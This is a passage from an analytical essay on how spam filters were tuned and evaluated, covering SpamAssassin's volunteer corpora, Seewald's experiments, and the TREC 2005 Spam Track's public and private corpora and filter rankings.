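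In 2007 the developers drafted plans for a SpamAssassin Challenge, modelled on the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. Entrants would write software to set the coefficients. They would get 90% of the logs from version 3.2.0, while the other 10% would be "saved, and not published". This would have stopped entrants from tuning directly on the test messages, but the hidden 10% would still have come from the same volunteers as the rest. The draft offered no prize and left the judging criteria undecided.

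Such a split can miss errors on kinds of mail that are rare in the corpus, as happened during work on version 3.3.0 in 2009. In the discussion recorded in SpamAssassin's *generate new scores for 3.3.0 release*, a contributor who had recruited several Japanese users pointed out three rules that fired on 90%, 52% and 44% of one user's ham. The genetic algorithm had given these rules fairly high coefficients because the corpus contained so little Japanese mail. The developers rewrote the rules, and two days later none of the three fired on that user's ham. They found the problem by adding a new kind of user and looking at that user's results separately. If a group supplies 0.1% of the ham, misclassifying all of it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall ham error rate.

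The contributor worried that there was "too little diversity" among the people supplying ham. The supply of spam was even more uneven, with two people providing about 93% of the roughly 2.6 million entries. Another developer cut their shares to 150,000 entries each before running the genetic algorithm, but they still supplied about two thirds of the spam in one of the runs.

The way people collected their mail could also cause errors. One contributor used a program that downloaded messages from Yahoo's website and reassembled them, which broke their digital signatures, so a rule for missing or invalid signatures fired on 35 apparently genuine PayPal messages. Mail could also be mislabeled. The 2019 script deletes one contributor's logs because that person's ham seemed to contain a lot of spam. It also requires at least ten contributors and 150,000 messages each of ham and spam.

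### SpamGuru's weights, refitted on recent mail

Sergeant had already said in his talk that filters based on word statistics reached 99% accuracy on one person's mail but only about 80 to 95% on the live mail of MessageLabs' customers. Some of those customers wanted the stock reports, marketing brochures and special offers that others would call spam. He advised people to retrain SpamAssassin on their own mail.

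SpamGuru, which IBM entered in the TREC 2005 contest, did something similar automatically. *IBM SpamGuru on the TREC 2005 Spam Track* (Segal, 2005) describes two components that each give a message a score from 0 to 1,000. The text component learns from words, and the other learns which mail servers have delivered spam in the past. SpamGuru multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

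SpamGuru chose the weights by the Nelder-Mead method, a search that needs only the value of a penalty at each point it tries. With two weights, the method starts from three candidate pairs, which form a triangle. It tries a point across the triangle from the worst corner, going further if that helps and drawing back if it doesn't. The triangle moves towards weights with a low penalty and shrinks around them. Segal's penalty reflected the relative importance of lost ham and missed spam. SpamGuru calculated it on the several thousand most recently labelled messages, so the weights could follow changes in the mail.

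SpamAssassin's developers set hundreds of coefficients using volunteers' mail and left many of them unchanged for years. SpamGuru repeatedly adjusted only two coefficients, using mail from the inbox it was protecting, which was the right source of tuning data. Adjusting two numbers on thousands of messages also leaves little room for fitting chance patterns.

Segal submitted the combination and both components as separate entries. The table gives the share of spam each entry missed when its threshold was set to lose 0.1% of ham. Mr. X, S.B. and T.M. are the three private collections.

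| Corpus | Text component alone | Server component alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public mail | 7.02% | 28.85% | 3.63% |
| Mr. X | 4.55% | 59.16% | 5.71% |
| S.B. | 17.16% | 61.94% | 15.48% |
| T.M. | 6.15% | 47.89% | 5.42% |

The combination was better than the text component on three corpora and worse on Mr. X, where a bug in SpamGuru affected the results. The largest gain by far was on the public mail. On the private collections, which of the two did better could depend on the threshold. At 0.2% ham error on S.B., the text component alone missed 9.94% of spam and the combination missed 11.87%. At 0.01% ham error on Mr. X, the combination missed 14.16% and the text component missed 17.01%.

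These results measure the value of adding the server component but not how much the moving window contributed, because Segal did not enter a version with fixed weights.

### One man's coefficients on three colleagues' mail

The most direct test of coefficients on other people's mail came from Alexander Seewald at the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where 94% of incoming mail was spam. *Combining Bayesian and Rule Score Learning* reports that in 2004 he tuned SpamAssassin 2.63 on 1,176 ham and 1,611 spam messages from his own account. He then tested it on 109 ham and 1,011 spam messages he received later, and on 475, 2,163 and 363 ham messages from three colleagues. He had no spam from the colleagues.

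For each message, Seewald recorded which of SpamAssassin's 500 or more rules it triggered, including the rules for the Bayesian component's verdict. He had been training that component on and off for six months. He tried four standard methods for learning coefficients from these records and chose linear regression, partly because its results could go straight into a SpamAssassin settings file. The other three methods gave similar error rates.

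| Coefficients | Seewald's later mail, all errors | Ham error, colleague A (475) | Ham error, colleague B (2,163) | Ham error, colleague C (363) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, no Bayesian component | 58.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Default, trained Bayesian component | 8.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Linear regression, trained Bayesian component | 1.9% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

The figures for Seewald's own mail can't be ham error rates, although the caption of his table labels every figure that way. A star marks a filter that lost no ham, and the 8.6% has a star, but a filter that lost no ham has a ham error rate of zero. The numbers fit if the column gives the share of all messages misclassified. Seewald reports elsewhere that the default filter without the Bayesian component missed 64.7% of the spam in his own mail, or 654 messages. Adding one lost ham message makes 655 errors in 1,120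 messages, or 58.5%.

Tuning on his own mail therefore helped Seewald a great deal, and it still helped on later messages from the same account. Most of the improvement over the standard filter came from the Bayesian component, which cut the error from 58.5% to 8.6% before he changed any coefficients.

His colleagues would have lost more ham with the tuned coefficients. The percentages correspond to about 45 lost messages out of 3,001 with the tuned coefficients and about 10 with the default ones, with or without the Bayesian component. Colleague B's losses rose from 6 or 7 messages to about 28, and colleague A's from 1 to 13. Colleague C's rose from 3 to 4, but the default coefficients lost 5 when they used the same Bayesian component as the tuned ones.

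Part of this increase may have come from the tuned filter being stricter. It caught much more spam, and a filter that does so usually blocks more ham too, whoever's mail it is. Seewald did not compare the filters at thresholds that let through equal amounts of spam, so we can't tell from his table how much of the increase came from strictness and how much from the filter suiting only its owner's mail.

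His own ham gives some help. In two-fold cross-validation on the training mail, where each half served once as the test part, linear regression lost none of his 1,176 ham messages. At his colleagues' average rate of 1.5%, it would have lost about 18. So strictness alone is an unlikely explanation, and I think distribution shift accounts for a good part of the colleagues' losses. (The comparison may flatter the filter on Seewald's mail, because the Bayesian component could have learned from some of those same messages.)

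Seewald next retrained the filter for each colleague. He split each colleague's ham in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped them. He compared his original approach with six kinds of retraining and measured missed spam on his own later mail.

| Training | Ham error for A, B, C | Spam error for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Seewald's mail only | 2.53%, 1.20%, 1.10% | not reported |
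| Colleague's ham, Seewald's spam | 4.63%, 0.79%, 1.65% | not reported |
| Colleague's ham, all Seewald's mail | 2.53%, 0.79%, 0.55% | not reported |
| Bayesian component first learns all the colleague's training ham, then as in row 2 | 5.68%, 1.16%, 2.20% | not reported |
| As in row 3, then a threshold that loses as little training ham as possible | 0.63%, 0.14%, 0.55% | 7.3%, 45.5%, 2.1% |
| As in row 3, then Bayesian component learns misclassified training ham and regression runs again | 0.21%, 0.32%, 0.55% | 3.2%, 4.9%, 2.1% |
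| As in row 3, then Bayesian component learns all misclassified training mail and regression runs again | 0.21%, 0.23%, 1.10% | 2.1%, 2.7%, 1.5% |

Simply adding the colleague's ham helped B and C but not A. Training the Bayesian component on all of that ham first made results worse for A and C. Seewald's explanation is that the component then recognised most of the training ham, so the regression gave too much weight to its output and too little to the other rules. That output was less reliable on ham the component had not been trained on. Choosing a threshold on training data causes the same problem.

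Colleague B's training ham included messages so similar to spam that moving the threshold far enough to protect all the ham let 45.5% of Seewald's spam through.

The last two methods repaired most of the damage. Each lost about 10 of the 3,001 ham messages, as few as the default coefficients had, and missed between 1.5% and 4.9% of the spam. The default coefficients had missed 64.7% without the Bayesian component and 9.5% with it. Seewald planned to use the last method for colleagues A and B. He picked it after comparing the methods on the same test messages, so its results are probably a little too good. The results also rest on his own spam, so it is unknown how much of their own spam his colleagues would have had to delete.

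With so few errors, single messages matter a lot. Two of the last method's four errors for colleague C were messages from the same sender. While checking errors, Seewald also found four spam messages among his colleagues' supposed ham, removed them and repeated all his experiments. Those four messages amount to a labelling error of roughly 0.1%, not far below the ham error rates he was trying to measure.

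Seewald's summary figure, a version of the total cost ratio, is even more fragile. It is the work of deleting all spam by hand divided by the work that remains with a filter. A missed spam message counts as 1, a lost mailing-list message as 50, a lost business message as 500 and a lost sensitive personal message as 1,000. The best ratio, 36.4 for colleague A, depended on one lost message, a newsletter about Italian cooking that Seewald weighted at 50 after asking its owner. If the lost message had been a business letter, the ratio would have been about 12.

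## The TREC 2005 contest: the same filters on public and private mail

Seewald tested his coefficients on three colleagues' ham but had none of their spam. The TREC 2005 contest ran 53 filters on ham and spam from four sources, so its results show whether the best filter for one source was also best for the others. Twelve groups entered 44 of the filters, and the organisers added nine versions of popular open-source filters after asking their developers for suitable settings. Cormack later wrote that the contest was meant to provide a laboratory for controlled experiments, not to identify the best entry.

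### One public corpus and three private ones

| Corpus | Ham | Spam | Whose mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 39,399 | 52,790 | Enron employees, 2001–2002, plus altered spam from 2005 |
| Mr. X | 9,038 | 40,048 | one man, August 2003 to March 2004 |
| S.B. | 6,231 | 775 | one person, 2005 |
| T.M. | 150,685 | 19,516 | one person, April 2002 to April 2005 |

Few people are willing to publish all their email, and those who are would need permission from everyone who wrote to them. Cormack and Lynam therefore built the public corpus around the mail of 150 employees of Enron, an energy company, which a US regulator had released during an investigation. About 100,000 of the released files were emails with headers, and 43,000 of those had more or less complete-looking headers. Only about 5% of the 43,000 were spam, so the organisers added roughly 50,000 spam messages from 2005. They altered the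 headers so that this spam appeared to have reached Enron's server in 2001 and 2002, and replaced the real recipients' names and addresses with those of Enron employees.

A learning filter could have gained an unfair advantage by detecting the forgery. Cormack and Lynam looked for clues to it by running SpamAssassin and Bogofilter on the mail and inspecting the word lists the filters had built. They found and removed a handful of clues, such as wrong daylight saving times and wrong server software versions.

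The private mail needed no such changes. Mr. X, the man from Cormack and Lynam's single-user study, had used the same address for twenty years. Almost half of S.B.'s ham came from four mailing lists. T.M.'s corpus covered all of one person's accounts, except for the spam that Gmail had already caught. The owners ran the filters on their own mail, so entrants never saw it. Cormack planned to keep these corpora in escrow for testing later filters.

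Cormack and Lynam used some of the competing filters to make the gold standard. They started with rough labels, ran a filter, and had a person re-examine every message on which the filter and the label disagreed, then repeated this with other filters. Mr. X's first labels came from SpamAssassin, which he had used and corrected while reading his mail. Five rounds of checking moved 421 messages from ham to spam and 8 from spam to ham. Without these corrections, a filter that correctly marked the 421 messages as spam would have appeared to misclassify over 4% of his ham.

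A wrong label can remain after this process if all the filters agree with it. The remaining errors therefore favour the filters used in the labelling, because a filter that classified such a message correctly would be marked wrong. Cormack and Lynam name SpamAssassin, Bogofilter, SpamProbe and CRM114 as filters used to label the public corpus. But the six best (1-ROCA)% scores on the public mail belong to four filters from the Jožef Stefan Institute and two versions of dbacl, an open-source filter by Laird Breyer. The labelling of S.B. used at least one filter from every participating group, which would spread any advantage among them. Errors in the gold standard may have shifted a few close scores, but they do not explain which filters scored best.

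T.M. may be a partial exception to the rule that entrants had no access to the private mail. Cormack and Lynam cite a web page by Tony Meyer for this corpus, and Meyer also entered SpamBayes in the contest. If he developed the filter using his own mail, he could have unintentionally tuned it to T.M. His main entry did rank higher there (9th) than on the other three corpora (16th, 14th and 18th). However, it used SpamBayes' default options, and the ranks of several filters with no connection to Meyer varied much more between corpora.

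### What the entrants could tune on

The groups submitted their filters between 27 and 29 July 2005, according to NIST's *Runs*, a list of all the entries. Only then did Cormack and Lynam release the public corpus. The groups had to run their filters on it unchanged and send in the results between 23 August and 13 September. The organisers trusted the groups to do this honestly, but they held copies of the submitted filters and used those for the private tests.

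For practice, entrants had a corpus that SpamAssassin's developers had made public years earlier. Its announcement, *fully-public corpus of mail available*, calls it "quite small" but big enough to compare results across filters. Before the deadline, thirteen groups also submitted trial versions of their filters. The organisers ran these on the practice corpus and on 150 Enron messages, then sent the groups the results. With 150 messages, one mistake changes the error rate by two thirds of a percentage point, so the Enron results could reveal a crash but were nearly useless for choosing between good settings.

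The rules let entrants build as much earlier data into their filters as they liked, and several did:

| Group | Earlier data or tuning that it reported |
|---|---|
| Pontifical Catholic University, Brazil | trained one final filter on the SpamAssassin corpus; trained the trial version on 2,500 spam messages from the web and 1,400 other documents |
| Dalhousie University | trained two trial versions on all or part of the SpamAssassin corpus |
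| University of Paris-Sud | trained its trial version on the SpamAssassin corpus |
| York University, Canada | trained two filters on a mixture of public and private email, which it also used to select features |
| IBM | had SpamGuru adjust two weights while running |
| Jožef Stefan Institute, CRM114, SpamBayes | no training before the contest |

The Brazilian group also tuned a number that controls how its filter treats words it has not seen before, using "a training corpus" that its abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* does not name. In describing the trial version, the group listed its errors on the SpamAssassin corpus as 98 missed spam messages and 45 lost ham messages, so it had been testing the filter on that corpus.

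A filter without earlier training can still have a tuned design. CRM114 multiplies its word counts by numbers its developers found by experiment. In the slides for their conference talk, *CRM114 vs. Mr X* (Assis, Yerazunis and colleagues, 2005), the developers boasted that their fastest versions could process all 4,147 messages of the SpamAssassin corpus in under a minute, and advised others to "test like crazy". They had probably tried many more variations than most of their rivals. They did none of this tuning on the TREC test mail, so any advantage it gave them had to carry over from other messages.

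The filters that started empty mostly beat those with earlier training. The best was ijsSPAM2, from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. It builds one statistical model of the characters in spam and another for ham, uses each to predict every character of a new message from the six before it, and assigns the message to the class whose model predicts it better. The filter from Brazil that trained on the SpamAssassin corpus ranked 36th on the public mail, 34th on Mr. X and 31st on T.M., but 12th on S.B. This may be because S.B.'s mailbox was the smallest, and earlier training should matter most when there is little mail to learn from. S.B.'s many mailing lists may also have made that mailbox more like the SpamAssassin corpus.

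### How the order changed

The table gives (1-ROCA)% for nine filters, with their ranks in brackets. Lower scores are better. The organisers ranked 49 filters on the public mail and T.M., and 53 on Mr. X and S.B.

| Filter | Public | Mr. X | S.B. | T.M. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jožef Stefan Institute (ijsSPAM2) | 0.019 (1) | 0.069 (7) | 0.285 (2) | 0.135 (1) |
| dbacl (lbSPAM2) | 0.037 (5) | 0.083 (9) | 0.835 (9) | 0.411 (11) |
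| CRM114, OSB Unique (crmSPAM3) | 0.042 (7) | 0.177 (16) | 0.231 (1) | 0.195 (7) |
| SpamGuru (621SPAM1) | 0.044 (8) | 2.616 (40) | 2.389 (23) | 0.161 (3) |
| Bogofilter | 0.048 (9) | 0.045 (1) | 1.426 (14) | 0.792 (21) |
| CRM114, Winnow (crmSPAM2) | 0.122 (14) | 0.051 (3) | 1.888 (17) | 0.166 (4) |
| SpamBayes (tamSPAM1) | 0.164 (16) | 0.138 (14) | 1.892 (18) | 0.294 (9) |
| York University (yorSPAM2) | 0.457 (23) | 0.051 (3) | 0.983 (10) | 0.619 (18) |
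| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (kidSPAM1) | 1.463 (31) | 1.274 (29) | 3.553 (32) | 0.530 (16) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If d is the difference between a filter's two ranks and n is the number of filters, then

rₛ = 1 − 6·Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Cormack and Lynam picked the best entry from each of the seven leading groups, by score on all four corpora combined. These are the filters in the table except OSB Unique and Bogofilter. On the public mail their order is ijsSPAM2, dbacl, SpamGuru, Winnow, SpamBayes, York, Beijing. On Mr. X it is Winnow and York (tied), ijsSPAM2, dbacl, SpamBayes, Beijing, SpamGuru. The squared differences in rank add up to 51.5, so the rank correlation is 1 − 309/336, or 0.08.

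Seven filters are too few to conclude from a correlation of 0.08 that the two orders don't agree. SpamGuru had a bug that made it fail on large messages, and leaving it out raises the correlation to about 0.33. Replacing Winnow with OSB Unique, which had nearly the same combined score (0.116 against 0.115), raises it from 0.08 to 0.25. For two unrelated orders of seven filters, the correlation varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.41.

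For the 49 filters that ran on both corpora, the correlation between results on the public mail and on Mr. X's mail is 0.78. It rises to 0.87 without the two SpamGuru entries that fell furthest on Mr. X's mail. Much of this agreement comes from the weaker filters, which did badly on every corpus. The Paris-Sud entry, for instance, was last or close to last on all four. The public ranking is less useful for choosing among good filters, since the correlation is only 0.42 for the twenty with the best combined scores.

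Some of the changes in rank among the leaders could easily be luck, including the Slovenian filter's drop from first place to seventh. The top eight scores on Mr. X run from 0.045 to 0.069, all inside the 95% confidence interval for Winnow alone (0.035 to 0.075).

York's change is too large for that. On Mr. X, York's interval was 0.039 to 0.067 (NIST's *yor*, a sheet of results for York's filters), well below SpamBayes's 0.111 to 0.171 (NIST's *tam*). York also beat SpamProbe on Mr. X, scoring 0.051 against 0.097. On the public mail, York's score was almost three times as bad as SpamBayes's and nearly eight times as bad as SpamProbe's.

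### CRM114 against itself

The clearest reversal is between two versions of the same program, CRM114. *CRM114 versus Mr. X*, by Assis, Yerazunis and colleagues, describes the four versions they entered. All four use pairs of words as features, with up to three other words between the two. OSB (orthogonal sparse bigrams) estimates from earlier mail how strongly each pair points to spam, then combines the estimates with a formula based on Bayes' rule. OSB Unique does the same but ignores repetitions of a pair within a message. Winnow gives each pair a weight, multiplies the weight up or down during training, and adds up the weights of the pairs it finds in a message.

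The table gives their (1-ROCA)% with 95% confidence intervals.

| Corpus | Winnow | OSB | OSB Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.122 (0.102–0.145) | 0.049 (0.035–0.068) | 0.042 (0.031–0.056) |
| Mr. X | 0.051 (0.035–0.075) | 0.218 (0.157–0.304) | 0.177 (0.128–0.246) |
| S.B. | 1.888 (1.315–2.704) | 0.393 (0.203–0.759) | 0.231 (0.142–0.377) |
| T.M. | 0.166 (0.138–0.201) | 0.272 (0.225–0.329) | 0.195 (0.160–0.238) |

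Winnow beat OSB on the Mr. X and T.M. mail but lost to it on the public and S.B. mail. The two filters' confidence intervals do not overlap on any of the four sets.

To obtain the intervals, Cormack and Lynam (2005), in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Spam Track*, drew 100 random resamples of each filter's results and measured how much the score varied. They did this on the log-odds scale, which for such small percentages is practically the same as taking logarithms. The standard error s of a logarithm is therefore about ln(upper limit / lower limit) / 3.92, and the difference between two filters with scores a and b, in standard errors, is

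z = ln(a / b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²)

The gap between Winnow and OSB is smallest on T.M., where ln(0.272/0.166) is 0.49 and each filter's standard error is about 0.097. This gives a z of about 3.6, while chance alone produces a value beyond 2 only about one time in twenty. On S.B., the public mail and Mr. X, z is 4.1, 4.8 and 5.6 respectively. The formula treats the two filters' chance errors as independent, but both filters read the same messages, so their errors were probably positively correlated and the evidence is if anything stronger.

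Assis and colleagues also reported a reversal between OSB and OSB Unique. They found plain OSB better on the public mail on every measure except (1-ROCA)%, and OSB Unique slightly better on S.B. The difference on S.B. is noise, since lam% was 1.64 for OSB Unique and 1.67 for OSB, with intervals of roughly 1.3 to 2.1 for both, and the difference in (1-ROCA)% has a z of only 1.3. OSB Unique had the better (1-ROCA)% on all four corpora, so there is no reversal by that measure.

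On T.M., whether OSB or OSB Unique did better depends on the measure. OSB had the better lam%, at 0.83 against 1.08, with intervals that don't overlap. OSB Unique had the better (1-ROCA)%, with a z of about 2.4 for the difference.

The reason Winnow and OSB changed places is harder to establish. It may be the mix of ham and spam, which Cormack and Lynam varied by testing filters on random subsets of the public mail. Winnow's (1-ROCA)% was 2.5 times OSB's with all the mail and 3.9 times with a quarter of the spam, but only 1.1 times with half the ham and 1.4 times with a quarter of the ham. (The run with half the spam probably malfunctioned, because Winnow let through 49% of that spam.) Winnow therefore seems to do relatively better when ham is scarce, as in Mr. X's mailbox. The T.M. mail does not fit this pattern, because 89% of it was ham and Winnow still did better than OSB.

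The two versions differed in more than how they combine features. Winnow ran as a separate Java program with its own rules for splitting text into words, while OSB read only the first 4,096 characters of each message. Cormack and Lynam add that CRM114's developers blamed a bug for the way Winnow's curve fell off outside the low ham error rates. The results show that these two programs changed places, but not which algorithm suits which mail.

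Assis and colleagues drew a more favorable conclusion. On each of the four corpora, they fixed each error rate at 1% in turn and measured the other, which gave eight comparisons. In all eight, at least one of their four versions of CRM114 was the best filter or statistically indistinguishable from the best. This gives CRM114 four chances in every comparison, but a user has to pick one version beforehand. A user who chose Winnow for its results on the Mr. X corpus and then used it on S.B.'s mail would have received 10.3% of the spam at a ham error rate of 1%, compared with 3.5% for OSB Unique.

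### Does the No Free Lunch theorem explain it?

Assis and colleagues suggested that the lack of a consistent winner might be a case of the No Free Lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready proved in 1997. In their talk, Assis and colleagues said that beyond some limit, any improvement "will always exact an equal performance penalty somewhere else".

The theorem is about averages over every possible problem, with each counted equally. Wolpert and Macready proved it for methods that search for the best value of a function, and Wolpert had already proved similar results for classifiers. To check the classifier version on a small case, suppose three new messages arrive. There are eight ways to label them as ham or spam, and each message is spam in exactly four of the eight. Whatever a filter decides about a message, it is wrong in half of the labellings, so it averages 1.5 mistakes on the three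 messages. A filter that calls everything ham gets the same average. Training doesn't help, because if all labellings are equally likely, old messages carry no information about new ones.

If email were like that, filters would average a (1-ROCA)% of 50, the score for guessing. The median scores that Assis and colleagues list for TREC entries range from 0.86 on the public mail to 2.85 on S.B. Spam filters work because next week's spam resembles this week's, and the theorem's average gives no extra weight to worlds where this is true.

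The theorem therefore does not rule out a filter that beats its rivals on all real mail, and the contest came quite close to producing one. Besides the Slovenian filter ijsSPAM2, 45 filters have scores on all four corpora, and ijsSPAM2 beat 37 of them on every corpus. The equal penalty that Assis and colleagues expected would fall mostly on arrangements of ham and spam that nobody will ever receive.

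Their practical advice, to test on several corpora, holds up without the theorem. The reversal between Winnow and OSB is reason enough.

### SpamAssassin's rules and the "Mr. X configuration"

SpamAssassin was the clearest case in the contest of a filter with coefficients tuned in advance on other people's mail. The organisers ran version 3.0.2 in three forms. One was "out of the box", one used only the Bayesian component, and they called the third the "Mr. X configuration". These are the (1-ROCA)% scores:

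| Corpus | Out of the box | Mr. X configuration | Bayesian component only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.516 | 0.345 | 0.059 |
| Mr. X | 0.091 | 0.065 | 0.097 |
| S.B. | 5.736 | 0.558 | 1.620 |
| T.M. | not run | 1.123 | 0.736 |

The filter's settings beat the out-of-the-box version on all three corpora where both ran, and they helped least on Mr. X's mail. The name suggests the filter was fitted to that mail, in which case overfitting should have made the settings help there and hurt elsewhere. The standard version's score, where lower is better, was 1.4 times as high on Mr. X, 1.5 times as high on the public mail and about ten times as high on S.B. Luck can't account for the difference on the public mail, since the intervals in *spamasas*, NIST's sheet of SpamAssassin's results, don't overlap. They are 0.305 to 0.390 for the fitted version and 0.464 to 0.574 for the standard one.

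Cormack and Lynam never describe the configuration. Mr. X had used SpamAssassin 2.60 and reported the mistakes he noticed, so the name may refer to a version that learned from corrected labels as his did. That would explain why it helped on other people's mail too, but it is a guess. Without knowing which settings changed or how anyone chose them, we cannot treat the result as evidence for or against overfitting.

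Someone who tested only on Mr. X's mail would have picked the Mr. X configuration, which scored 0.065 there against 0.097 for the Bayesian component. On the public mail, the Bayesian component alone did almost six times better, with an interval of 0.044 to 0.081. The difference on Mr. X's mail could be chance, because SpamProbe also scored 0.097 there and NIST's *spamprobe* gives it an interval of 0.063 to 0.150, which includes 0.065. Even if it was chance, testing on his mail would not have revealed the large gap on the public corpus.

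York's filter also used SpamAssassin's code to apply its rules, then combined the result with a method that compares each message with similar earlier ones. Three entries therefore contained SpamAssassin's rules, and all three ranked much higher on Mr. X than on the public mail. York ranked 3rd on Mr. X and 23rd on the public mail, the Mr. X configuration 6th and 22nd, and the out-of-the-box version 10th and 24th. The Bayesian component without the rules ranked 11th on both.

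Two of these three entries are among the twenty filters with the best combined scores. Without them, the correlation between the public and Mr. X rankings rises from 0.42 to 0.72. Choosing which filters to leave out after seeing the results inflates the second figure, but one shared set of rules does seem to explain much of the change in ranking among the top filters.

The rules may have worked less well on the public mail because many of them examine headers, and the organisers had rewritten the headers of the spam. This can't be the whole explanation, because York and the Mr. X configuration ranked only 18th and 23rd on T.M., where the headers were real. Mr. X's mail may have been more like the volunteers' mail on which SpamAssassin's developers had tuned the coefficients. That would be distribution shift of the kind Seewald's colleagues experienced. The three forms of SpamAssassin may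 also have learned from the labels in different ways, so the contest does not isolate the effect of the rules.

### Was the public corpus the odd one out?

Cormack and Lynam had expected large anomalies in the public results because of the way they had assembled the mail. After a preliminary analysis they concluded that public and private results differed no more than the private results differed from one another. They published no figures for this comparison, but their table of scores makes it possible to calculate some. These are the rank correlations of (1-ROCA)% for the 46 filters that ran on all four corpora:

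| | Mr. X | S.B. | T.M. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Mr. X | | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| S.B. | | | 0.75 |

On average, the public ranking agreed slightly better with the private rankings (0.79) than the private rankings agreed with each other (0.70). Some of this is due to size. S.B. contains only 775 spam messages, so luck affects its ranking more, which lowers every correlation involving it. But the lowest correlation is between Mr. X and T.M., which are both much larger. Part of that disagreement comes from SpamGuru's bug, which made its rank differ by 37 places between the two.

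The level of the scores is less reassuring about the public corpus. It was the easiest of the four, both for the best filter (0.019, against 0.045 on Mr. X, 0.135 on T.M. and 0.231 on S.B.) and for the median entry. Cormack inferred from the results that no filter had detected the forged spam. A filter that recognised all of it would have made almost no mistakes, but a weak clue left in the headers could have helped many filters a little. If it helped them about equally, their scores would have improved but their order would have stayed the same, so the correlations could not reveal it.

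The public corpus predicted how filters would compare on a private mailbox about as well as another private mailbox would have, but neither predicted the order of the best filters very well. The order changed even though the entrants built their filters without the public corpus or Mr. X's mail, apart from feedback on 150 Enron messages. So if a classifier leads on a public benchmark and then falls behind on private data, that alone is not evidence that its developers tuned it to the benchmark. Separating the effect of tuning from the effect of differences in the mail would require testing two otherwise identical filters on the private mail, one tuned on the public mail and one not. No group could enter a filter tuned on the public corpus, because TREC collected the filters before releasing it.

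## Results reported after the TREC corpus was released

Anyone can now tune a filter on the public TREC corpus. Its 92,189 messages and their labels are free to download, according to the University of Waterloo's *About the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus*, and TREC's usage agreement permits research and development of email systems. Cormack and Lynam had suggested another round of blind testing before the general release. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) reports that by the next year's contest, the organisers were supplying the corpus to entrants for training and development.

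A developer who has the corpus can run a filter on it, read the mistakes, change something and run it again. This isn't cheating, but the published score is then the best of several attempts, so it overstates the filter's accuracy even if every version was equally good. Readers rarely learn how many attempts there were. The developer also fixes mistakes that happen to occur in this corpus, but the published scores of rival filters come from versions submitted in July 2005, before their developers could see any of their filters' mistakes on it.

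### SpamGuru's bug and IBM's later code

IBM's SpamGuru treated every message longer than 100,000 characters as ham. Segal called the bug minor in the slides for his conference talk. Segal's notebook paper gives results on Mr. X's mail before and after the correction:

| Ham error allowed | Spam missed, contest version | Spam missed, corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 14.16% | 13.46% |
| 0.02% | 12.13% | 12.82% |
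| 0.1% | 5.71% | 3.99% |
| 0.2% | 3.96% | 1.60% |
| 1% | 2.96% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 2.62% | 0.04% |

The last row shows the bug most clearly. A user willing to lose half of all ham would still have received 2.62% of the spam, or about 1,050 messages, because no sensible threshold could catch them. A spam message with the lowest possible score ranks below practically every ham message, so these messages alone account for almost all of SpamGuru's (1-ROCA)% of 2.616. SpamGuru ranked 40th on Mr. X by that measure, but sixth by the amount of spam missed at 0.1% ham error.

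Segal gives no (1-ROCA)% for the corrected version, but his full table shows that it must lie between roughly 0.04 and 0.10, since the share of missed spam can only fall as the allowed ham error rises. Even the worst score in that range would have placed about eleventh. The same bug probably worsened the score on S.B., where SpamGuru missed 2.19% of spam at 50% ham error and had a (1-ROCA)% of 2.389.

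Removing SpamGuru's length limit is hard to object to, because the limit was a mistake regardless of which mailbox exposed it, and removing it doesn't tune the filter to Mr. X's mail. But the comparison is then between a repaired SpamGuru and unrepaired rivals, and CRM114's developers had also found a bug in their filter.

IBM's later result is harder to judge. According to the abstract of Segal's final paper in NIST's proceedings, IBM's latest code, with the weaknesses fixed "as well as other enhancements", was on par with the best 2005 filters on the public corpus. Fixing the length limit can't explain all of that improvement. On the public mail, the contest version of IBM's filter, SpamGuru, missed only 0.01% of spam at 50% ham error, so at most about eight spam messages were over the limit. Catching all of them would lower (1-ROCA)% by no more than 0.015. SpamGuru's official score was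 0.044 (interval 0.034 to 0.058) in NIST's *621*, a sheet of IBM's results. Fixing the limit alone would therefore have lowered the score to about 0.03 at best, still above the winner's 0.019.

If "on par" means a score near 0.02, other changes, which the abstract does not list, accounted for the rest of the improvement. These changes may have made the filter better in general, or they may partly have fitted it to the public messages, which IBM could read by then. A test on new mail could have settled the question, but IBM did not enter the 2006 contest.

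### SpamBayes and the corpus its author left out

Tony Meyer had access to the T.M. corpus before he submitted SpamBayes, so he leaves those results out of his analysis in *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes*. He says only that they were broadly similar to the results on the public and Mr. X mail. The omitted results include his main entry's best placing.

One of Meyer's other entries turned on nearly all of SpamBayes's optional ways of extracting features from a message, as some users like to do. In September 2005 he told a user that this version was doing worse than the default one in initial tests (quoted in Brown, 2005, *Tony Meyer*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list). Two months later, he wrote in *SpamBayes and TREC* (Meyer, 2005) that the default version seemed to have been the best.

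The official scores are more mixed. Lower is better throughout:

| Version | Mr. X, (1-ROCA)% | Mr. X, spam missed at 0.1% ham error | S.B., (1-ROCA)% | S.B., spam missed at 0.1% ham error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 0.138 | 6.51% | 1.892 | 40.52% |
| Word pairs, repeated training | 0.257 | 58.80% | 1.934 | 96.49% |
| Nearly all options, repeated training | 0.159 | 46.24% | 1.421 | 89.68% |

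At a ham error of 0.1%, the version with nearly all options was far worse than the defaults on both mailboxes. On (1-ROCA)% it was slightly worse on Mr. X and better on S.B. But it also used a different training method. After each mistake, it went over the latest 1,000 ham and 1,000 spam messages up to ten times, trying to classify them all correctly, and it took twelve days to process Mr. X's mail. The second version in the table trained in the same way without most of the options, and it was worse on all four figures. So the options seem to have improved the results, while the repeated training or the word pairs seem to have worsened them. Meyer called the comparison of his versions "extremely unclear".

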